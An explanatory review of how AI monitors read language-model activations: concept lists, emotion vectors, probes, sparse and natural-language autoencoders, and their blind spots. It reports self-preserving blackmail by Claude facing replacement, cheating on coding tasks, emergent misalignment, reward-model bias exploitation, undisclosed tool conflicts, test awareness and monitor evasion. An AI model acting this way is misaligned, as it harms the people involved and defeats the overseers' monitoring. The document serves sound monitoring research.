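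The concept pack *sumo-wordnet-v4* has five levels, which contain 5, 56, 1,037, 2,069 and 4,102 concepts from top to bottom. Its developers describe it as the complete SUMO ontology, but it has less than a third as many entries as SUMO with all its specialised ontologies. They replaced SUMO's abstract top categories with five others: minds and agents, created things, the physical world, living things, and information. These look more like library sections and are probably easier for someone watching a monitor to understand.

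The developers added nine concepts of their own for AI safety. Three concern personas, including one that masks true beliefs. Another three concern self-awareness, including a "fawn response" (appeasing behaviour) and the systematic suppression of the model's reasoning. The last three concern what the developers call techno-mysticism, such as messianic reasoning and beliefs centred on the singularity.

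SUMO and WordNet lacked these concepts because people wrote them to describe the world and the English language, and had no reason to include an assistant that hides its beliefs behind a compliant persona. Everyone agrees that dogs and hotels exist, but people dispute whether a model has true beliefs that a persona masks. A probe trained on stories about masked beliefs will produce readings whether or not the model has such beliefs.

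HatCat's *lens-gemma-3-4b-first-light-v1* contains lenses trained on a small Gemma model for 7,947 concepts from a related pack. Each lens is a three-layer neural network trained on 50 examples with the concept and 50 without. The lenses take up 5.1 GB in total, or about 320,000 parameters each if a parameter takes two bytes. Abdelwahab and colleagues used thousands of examples per concept and got most of the accuracy with 80 parameters. With so many parameters and so few examples, a lens should be judged only by its performance on new text.

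HatCat's developers tested each lens on 40 more examples, but neither the project's home page nor the page for the lenses gives a detection accuracy. Even with the results, there would be a lot of uncertainty, since a lens that classified 36 of the 40 examples correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The home page lists a delay of under 25 milliseconds, a memory requirement of under 1 GB, and "94% suppression" for steering, but doesn't describe the test behind the suppression figure.

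The monitor appears not to keep all the lenses loaded, since together they take up five times the memory figure. The concept pack's page mentions "hierarchical lens loading", which requires every concept to have a proper parent. If this means that the lens for a specific concept runs only after its parent's lens has responded, the categories must be decodable and the model's activations must also follow the pack's hierarchy, for which the evidence is weaker.

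To detect deception, HatCat compares the outputs of its lenses on the activations with those of a second set applied to the text the model is writing. It reports deception if the two disagree strongly. This is sensible because a model that plans one thing and writes another should produce such a disagreement. But an error in one of the lenses can also produce one, and without accuracy figures nobody can tell how often that happens.

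HatCat's developers don't present their list as the right one. Their *Fractal Transparency Web* proposes an ecosystem of many packs, with translations between their ontologies, because a model might learn to evade one set of lenses but many would be harder to evade. It also states that such an ecosystem doesn't guarantee safety.

### A list of emotion words

Anthropic's work on emotions also starts from a list, but goes much further in testing whether the model uses the concepts. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word, spread over 100 topics, in which a character feels the emotion. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

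They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If *m*(*e*) is the average for emotion *e*, its vector is

*v*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − (average of *m* over all 171 emotions)

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as the short-story form. The researchers also removed the directions that account for half the variation among emotionally neutral texts. To measure an emotion in new text, they projected the text's activation onto that emotion's vector.

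Psychologists would recognise the two directions along which the vectors vary most. The first runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second runs roughly from calm to intense and has a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Together they account for 41% of the variation among the vectors, and synonyms have similar vectors, so the model doesn't have 171 independent emotion categories. The procedure returns 171 vectors because the researchers supplied 171 words.

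Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by this pattern and expected that simple word vectors might show something similar. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well word vectors can identify the emotions, using 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same prompt. Averaging fixed vectors for the words in each story, without a language model, identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of held-out stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. A story about grief contains related vocabulary even if it never uses the word "grief", so recognising the emotion may require only vocabulary.

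Other tests are harder to explain this way. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude nearly identical messages from someone who had taken Tylenol, changing only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the reading for "afraid" rose and the one for "calm" fell. They also added emotion vectors to the model's activations while it chose between pairs of activities, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The ratings ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

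Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test more relevant to monitoring. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of these scenarios. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. In programming tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, steering towards "desperate" also made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning still seemed composed. These results are good evidence for a match in the sense of use, and for the value of monitors that read activations as well as text. Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) reproduced the vectors and their correlation with preferences in Llama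 3.1 8B, so the basic pattern isn't unique to Claude.

Anthropic suggests that a spike in desperation could serve as an early warning, and that monitoring emotions might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours because desperation can arise in many situations. But a monitor would need more than a threshold for each emotion. Lowering the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, so an unusually low reading can be a bad sign. A moderate push towards "anger" increased it too, while a strong one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company instead. Engineers can use the list to choose what to measure, but they have to find out by experiment which readings are dangerous.

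The same research shows that testing a monitor only on data like its training data can miss a failure. The emotion vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant at the moment, so Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe for a character's lasting emotional state, including emotions that the character hides. On held-out dialogues, the probe picked the correct emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the scenario. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

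### Training the match in

If a model's features don't match a list of concepts, engineers can train a sparse autoencoder with features that do. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserved particular latents of a sparse autoencoder for particular concepts. Their ontology was a flat list of six relations between a person and a fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people, then trained an autoencoder with 100,000 ordinary latents and six reserved ones, called slots.

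They trained the autoencoder in the usual way first, then added terms to the loss. The most important one rewards the right slot for being more active than the other five:

binding loss = −log [ exp(*z*ᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) ]

Here *z*ᵣ is the activity of the slot for the relation the question asks about, and the sum runs over all six slots. If all six are equally active, the loss is log 6, or about 1.79. If the right slot has activity 3 and the others have 0, the loss falls to 0.22. Other terms discourage the ordinary latents from carrying the same information and require the slots to be enough to predict the answer.

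| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right slot most active, training questions | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Right slot most active, new wording | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Answer changes as intended | below 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.000065 | 0.074 |

For the third row, the researchers asked GPT-2 about one relation, such as the city where a person works, while adding the direction for another, such as the person's university. At layer 6, GPT-2 named the university instead in 85% of cases. This rate depended on the strength of the added direction, falling to 54% at half the strength and 23% at five times the strength.

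The reconstruction error at layer 6 was about 1,100 times the error at layer 0. Some of this difference could come from larger activations in the later layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the slots reduce accuracy. Comparing autoencoders with and without slots at the same layer would be more informative.

AlignSAE's success at layer 6 shows that GPT-2's activations there distinguish the six relations, as expected after fine-tuning on questions about exactly those six. At layer 0, the same training did no better than guessing on new wording, because it can't add information that the activations lack. But an ordinary autoencoder spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents, so the binding loss is what gave each relation its own slot. The same method could probably produce slots for a different list, such as "facts about places" and "facts about education", because activations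 that distinguish six relations also distinguish groups of them.

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, inserted the list into the model itself. They worked with a small network that turns sentences into vectors of 384 numbers. Their added layer takes the network's activation *x*, measures its dot product with the vectors for 100 concepts, and rebuilds an activation from those 100 readings alone:

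readings = *M* *x*

*x*′ = *M*⁺ *M* *x*

The rows of *M* are the concept vectors, produced by running each concept's name or description through the earlier layers. The pseudo-inverse *M*⁺ turns the readings back into an activation. Anything the 100 concepts can't express is lost, so the researchers retrained the later layers to imitate the original network, which took about five to eight hours on one graphics processor.

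A search program chooses the concepts from Wikipedia's category graph. It starts at the most general category and measures how much a set of texts varies along each concept's vector. It moves on to a subcategory if the texts vary more along the subcategory's vector than along its parent's. People wrote the category names, but the selection depends partly on the network's activations.

The table shows results for one version whose concepts were chosen from general text. The tasks were to identify a news story's topic, whether a review was positive, and the type of thing an encyclopedia entry describes.

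| | News topics | Reviews | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, accuracy | 91.6% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| With 100 concepts, new classifier | 91.8% | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| With 100 concepts, original classifier | 90.9% | 87.7% | 98.1% |
| Same answer as the original (new classifier) | 95.6% | 94.3% | 98.9% |

Accuracy fell only slightly, but the tasks are simple, with at most 14 possible answers, and the network is tiny compared with a chatbot. The results don't show that writing or reasoning would be affected as little by the same method.

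Good performance also can't show that the network's own concepts match the 100 on the list, because a different list can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose each activation has three numbers. The vector for politics is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for business is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (2, 1, 5) gives a reading of 2 for each concept, and the layer rebuilds it as (2, 1, 0). If we replace business with taxation, whose vector is (0, 1, 0), the readings change to 2 and 1, but the rebuilt activation is still (2, 1, 0). The later layers receive the same numbers under both lists, so the network gives the same answers. This holds for any two lists whose vectors span the same space, and there are infinitely many such lists. Good performance shows only that the space contains enough information for the task.

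The company Guide Labs wants to introduce the list much earlier, during a model's initial training. Its *Atlas* is a library of more than 33,000 concepts, drawn from web text, code, mathematics and science, for supervising the model's representations. If this works, the model would be organised partly by a human list because its developers trained it to be. Finding those categories inside it would be little evidence of which categories a model forms when it learns from text alone.

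## What a monitor with fixed categories misses

Even when every probe works as designed, a monitor will miss something a model represents if it isn't on the monitor's list or if the model divides a listed concept differently. Experiments have shown some of these gaps directly, while others are inferred from what researchers have found in models' activations.

| Gap | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
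| No entry | A villainous persona behind a model's bad advice | Experiment |
| Too coarse | "Harmful" includes requests that only sound harmful | Experiment |
| Too fine | An entry for each bad habit, none for what links them | Experiment on autoencoder latents, inferred for human lists |
| Combination | A right answer, a wrong tool result and no mention of the conflict | Inferred |
| Shift with context | "Factual" and "not factual" swap during a conversation | Experiment |
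| Not yes-or-no | Uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday | Inferred from experiments on weekdays |
| Further training | Probes for personal information fail after fine-tuning | Experiment |

### The toxic persona

The best example of a dangerous category that nobody had listed comes from OpenAI. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training it on bad advice in a single field. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

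An engineer listing concepts to watch during this training might have included "insecure code" or "wrong advice about cars", but neither would explain the bank robbery. To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after the fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became malicious. The ten latents with the strongest effects could also suppress the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models when the researchers subtracted them.

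The most powerful of the ten latents was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Its activity increased more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

The latent also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the latent's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while their test for misaligned answers still scored 0%. The test detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

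This search was easier than the one a monitor would face in practice. The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that brought it out. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but the researchers don't know how well they could have identified the causes without knowing what behaviour to test for. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so its effects were likely to stand out. And people easily named the category once they found it, so an engineer could now add a probe for it.

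Another category that a fixed list would probably miss is "writes in English but is really Russian", even if the list included "Russian language". Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a tool that describes activations in ordinary text. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as "really" a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. One message mentioned vodka, but this representation appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The likely cause, which they found later, was training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English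 but the reply had not.

### Too coarse and too fine

"Misalignment" is too coarse a category. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona latent to GPT-4o's activations, the model recommended more illegal actions but did not make more factual errors. Adding a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Two models could therefore get the same score on a general misalignment probe and misbehave in different ways.

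The category "harmful request" has a similar problem. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, asking how to kill a Python process is safe because it means stopping a program. Such probes are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the prompt's words. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was as small as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but were benign. The probes therefore partly detect how harmful a request sounds.

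Categories can also be too fine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training included text about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and it had learned to exploit 47 of them. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending doctors. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them.

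A sparse autoencoder gave the agents latents for individual biases, such as one toward chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias. It didn't reliably help them succeed. A human-written list of individual biases would presumably lack the general idea too. But this autoencoder was trained only on general text. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the misbehaving model.

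### Combinations and degrees

A response can be a problem even if every concept in it is harmless. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. When the researchers traced the computation, they found one feature for numbers ending in 91 and another for numbers ending in 92. Probes for both features could have worked perfectly without raising an alarm, because the problem was that Claude didn't disclose the conflict between the two answers. A probe for deception might have helped, since the text descriptions of Claude's activations did refer to deception, but only when it wrote the answer.

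Engineers can train a probe for a combination of concepts once they've thought of it, but they can't train one for every combination. A list of 8,000 concepts has about 32 million pairs and 85 billion groups of three. Nobody knows how many of these combinations matter, so the claim that this leaves a gap is an inference.

Some evidence suggests that "harmful intent" is itself a combination of concepts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that no single autoencoder latent could identify harmful requests, even in their training data, while about 20 latents together could. They suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, and that a successful probe may mix many concepts. But they say it is also possible that the model has the concept and the autoencoder failed to learn it.

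Yes-or-no probes may also miss differences of degree. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, uncertainty about the day moved Llama's activation towards the centre of the weekday circle. If a monitor used one probe for each day, all seven scores might then fall below their thresholds, and the monitor would report no day.

A linear probe for certainty couldn't solve this using only the two numbers that define the circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the centre is their average, so a linear probe's score there is the average of its scores for the seven days. If all seven scores are above the threshold, the centre's score must be too. A probe that measures distance from the centre would work, and so might a linear probe that uses other parts of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that linear methods miss information a model stores nonlinearly. It is unclear how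 often this matters for safety.

### Conversations that reverse a probe

The meaning of a probe's reading can change while the model stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Then they told it that today was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe now scored false answers to science questions as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way.

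The first probe may have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers trained another on data that included opposite-day examples with the correct labels. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences). In a role-play in which two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth. A story explicitly presented as science fiction changed the readings much less.

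Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to a role that the conversation suggests. If so, the probe may be measuring what counts as true for that role. For a monitor, it makes little difference whether the category has moved or the probe never quite captured it. A "factual" reading is least reliable on the subject of the conversation, which is probably the subject the engineer cares about most.

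### What fine-tuning does to a probe

Companies often update a model and would like to keep their existing probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small chat models and retested them after various updates. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of tests, compared with 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Across all the updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a drop that large in 57% of tests.

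A probe can lose many detections even when its AUC drops only slightly. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median drop in AUC was only 0.014. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the share of real cases they caught typically fell by 12 percentage points.

Tsatsos got a more encouraging result by moving probes from four base models to chat and reasoning models trained from them. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is partly because, if the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old direction still captures cos θ of the distance between the two classes. For 35 degrees that is 82%, which can be enough to tell the classes apart if they were originally far apart.

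The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan also tested a probe trained on XSTest, and it was the most stable of the four kinds of probe, with a large drop in only 8% of tests. But the choice of prompts can't fully explain the disagreement, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that XSTest probes on two Qwen models got worse after the models were trained further on refusals.

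Where a probe reads in the text may matter too. Duan's probes read the last token before the model answers, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred well between base and final models when they read the text itself. At the last position, even probes trained on the final model often did worse than those trained on the base model.

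Fine-tuning usually seems to move a category's representation without erasing it. Duan retrained the probes on the updated models and recovered most of the lost performance. In a separate test, realigning the activations, which needs no new labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. A company can therefore fix this gap, but only if it checks its probes after every round of fine-tuning, which is a lot of work with thousands of probes.

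### Eight false alarms per response

One response to these gaps is to make the list longer, as HatCat does with its roughly 8,000 concepts. The following illustration shows one cost of this. Suppose a monitor has 8,000 independent probes and each raises a false alarm on 0.1% of responses. The expected number of false alarms per response is

8,000 × 0.001 = 8

and the chance of a response with none is 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

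To estimate how many cases stricter thresholds would miss, suppose each probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when the concept is absent and 4 when it's present. This would be an excellent probe, with an AUC of 0.998.

| False alarms per probe | Expected false alarms per response | Real cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 82% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 | 63% |
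| 1 in 800,000 | 0.01 | 24% |

The last threshold gives a tolerable one false alarm per hundred responses, but it misses three quarters of what the monitor should catch. It would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a probe's false-alarm rate is no higher than 1 in 800,000, an engineer would need to test it on about 2.4 million responses without the concept and see no false alarms.

Real probes aren't independent. Those for dog, canine and carnivore would often fire together, so the false alarms would be concentrated in fewer responses, but the average would still be eight per response. More importantly, most of the 8,000 concepts are harmless and need no alarm. If only 20 are dangerous, the original threshold gives 0.02 false alarms per response, or one in every 50 responses. The full list can still be useful for exploring what a model is doing.

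### Why variance explained can't measure coverage

It would be useful to have a number for how much of a model a list covers. An obvious candidate is the share of variance explained. Researchers rebuild each activation *x* as a sum of multiples of the concept vectors, call the result *x̂*, and compute

variance explained = 1 − Σ ‖ *x* − *x̂* ‖² / Σ ‖ *x* − *x̄* ‖²

where *x̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

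A second illustration uses a model whose activations have 2,048 numbers, as in Gemma 2B, and a list of 2,048 concepts whose vectors are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Weighted sums of these vectors can reproduce any activation exactly. In the same way, two arrows on a sheet of paper can be scaled and added to reach any point on it, as long as they don't lie along one line. The variance explained is therefore 100% whatever the concepts are, even if the list contains only foods and has no entry for deception.

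A sparse reconstruction is a better measure because it limits how many concepts can contribute to each activation. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) expresses the general problem as minimising

‖ *x* − *D* *f* ‖² + λ ‖ *f* ‖₀

This is much like a sparse autoencoder's loss, except that ‖ *f* ‖₀ counts the active entries of *f* instead of adding them up. To test a human-built list of concepts, researchers would fix its concept vectors as the columns of *D*.

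For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1, 0). The table gives the squared error of the best reconstruction from each of two lists.

| Vectors on the list | Both allowed | Only one allowed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 0.5 |

The two lists are equally good if both vectors in each can be used. If only one can be used, the first list still rebuilds the activation exactly, but the second gets no closer than (0.5, 0.5). So the sparse version measures whether a few listed concepts are enough to describe what is active at a given moment. Researchers would need to compare the score with that of a random list of the same length, because a longer list is more likely to contain a vector that fits by chance.

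Even this measure barely changes when failures are limited to rare categories. If a dangerous category appears on one token in 100,000, a complete failure on those tokens would lower the variance explained by only about 0.001 percentage points, assuming they vary as much as other tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is in practice.

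### Known dangers

A monitor for known dangers doesn't need a complete ontology. For example, a probe for harmful requests can work without probes for unrelated concepts such as dogs and hotels. Ordinary probes have done better than the latents of sparse autoencoders at detecting known dangers.

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested both on requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including some requests that only sounded harmful. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a handful of latents scored close to that on data like their training set but clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

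Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Linear probes trained on its reconstructions lost 0.04 to 0.05 in AUC on the new data. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move towards methods it can test on practical tasks with current models.

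Differences in training data and threshold choice may explain why the AUC of 0.999 looks so much better than the results of Tsatsos's experiment, where probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests. Those probes were trained on only 450 prompts, about a ninth as many as the probes that scored 0.999. AUC also measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so a probe with an excellent AUC can still raise many false alarms if its threshold is too low for new data.

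Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. Most had nothing to do with harm, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, the researchers chose the best method on one set of data and measured its AUC on another. They did this with and without latent-based probes among the options. In the standard setting, latent-based probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average AUC. Including them also brought no meaningful improvement with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test data differed from the training data, ordinary probes again tended to do better.

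These results are compatible with the discovery of the toxic persona. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders have done poorly on tasks where the researcher starts with a concept, such as detecting it, and well on tasks where the goal is to find the concept, as with the toxic persona. Smith and colleagues saw this on a smaller scale. By examining their autoencoder's latents, they found that all the questions in an early version of their data were harmless, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They fixed this before comparing the methods, so the autoencoder helped them improve the probe, although the probe did better in the comparison.

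### Descriptions in free text

A newer approach replaces the list with sentences. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the Russian case consists of two copies of a language model. One receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

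‖ *h* − *R*(*z*) ‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the second model's reconstruction. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a less technical account, explains that researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the activation encodes. They can check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild it.

Both models first learn from another Claude model's summaries of the text behind each activation, which is enough to explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raises this to between 60% and 80%. The figure means more here than it would for 2,048 concept vectors, because the description has to be short. Shuffling a description's points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code between the two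 models.

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description contained the false claim that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims repeated in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Training didn't noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers could measure this rate only for claims about the text, and claims about what the model suspects or intends are much harder to check.

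The researchers did find some indirect evidence for one such claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 represents a situation as a test. Descriptions containing this claim appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. By comparison, they appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The descriptions became more common when the researchers steered the model's activations towards "this is a test", and became less common or stayed at the same level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, though the percentages don't show how strongly the model expects a test.

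In the audit of the Haiku model with the hidden motive, agents using a natural language autoencoder could discover that the model was exploiting known biases, even without access to its training data. But when the autoencoder was trained on a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned individual biases without the idea that linked them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in related tools that answer questions about an activation.

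The computation this method requires also limits what it can monitor. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens of text, and training the pair for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Engineers could run probes, which need little computation, on every response, use natural language autoencoders to investigate a few, and then train new probes for whatever they find.

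Free text can describe many things that no list contains, such as a user who is "really" Russian, but it still uses human words. The initial training on readable summaries encourages this, as does a penalty for straying from normal language. The text could therefore describe a category that people lack with a familiar but misleading word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. The descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, which could include such information or consist only of ordinary details that didn't fit into 500 tokens.
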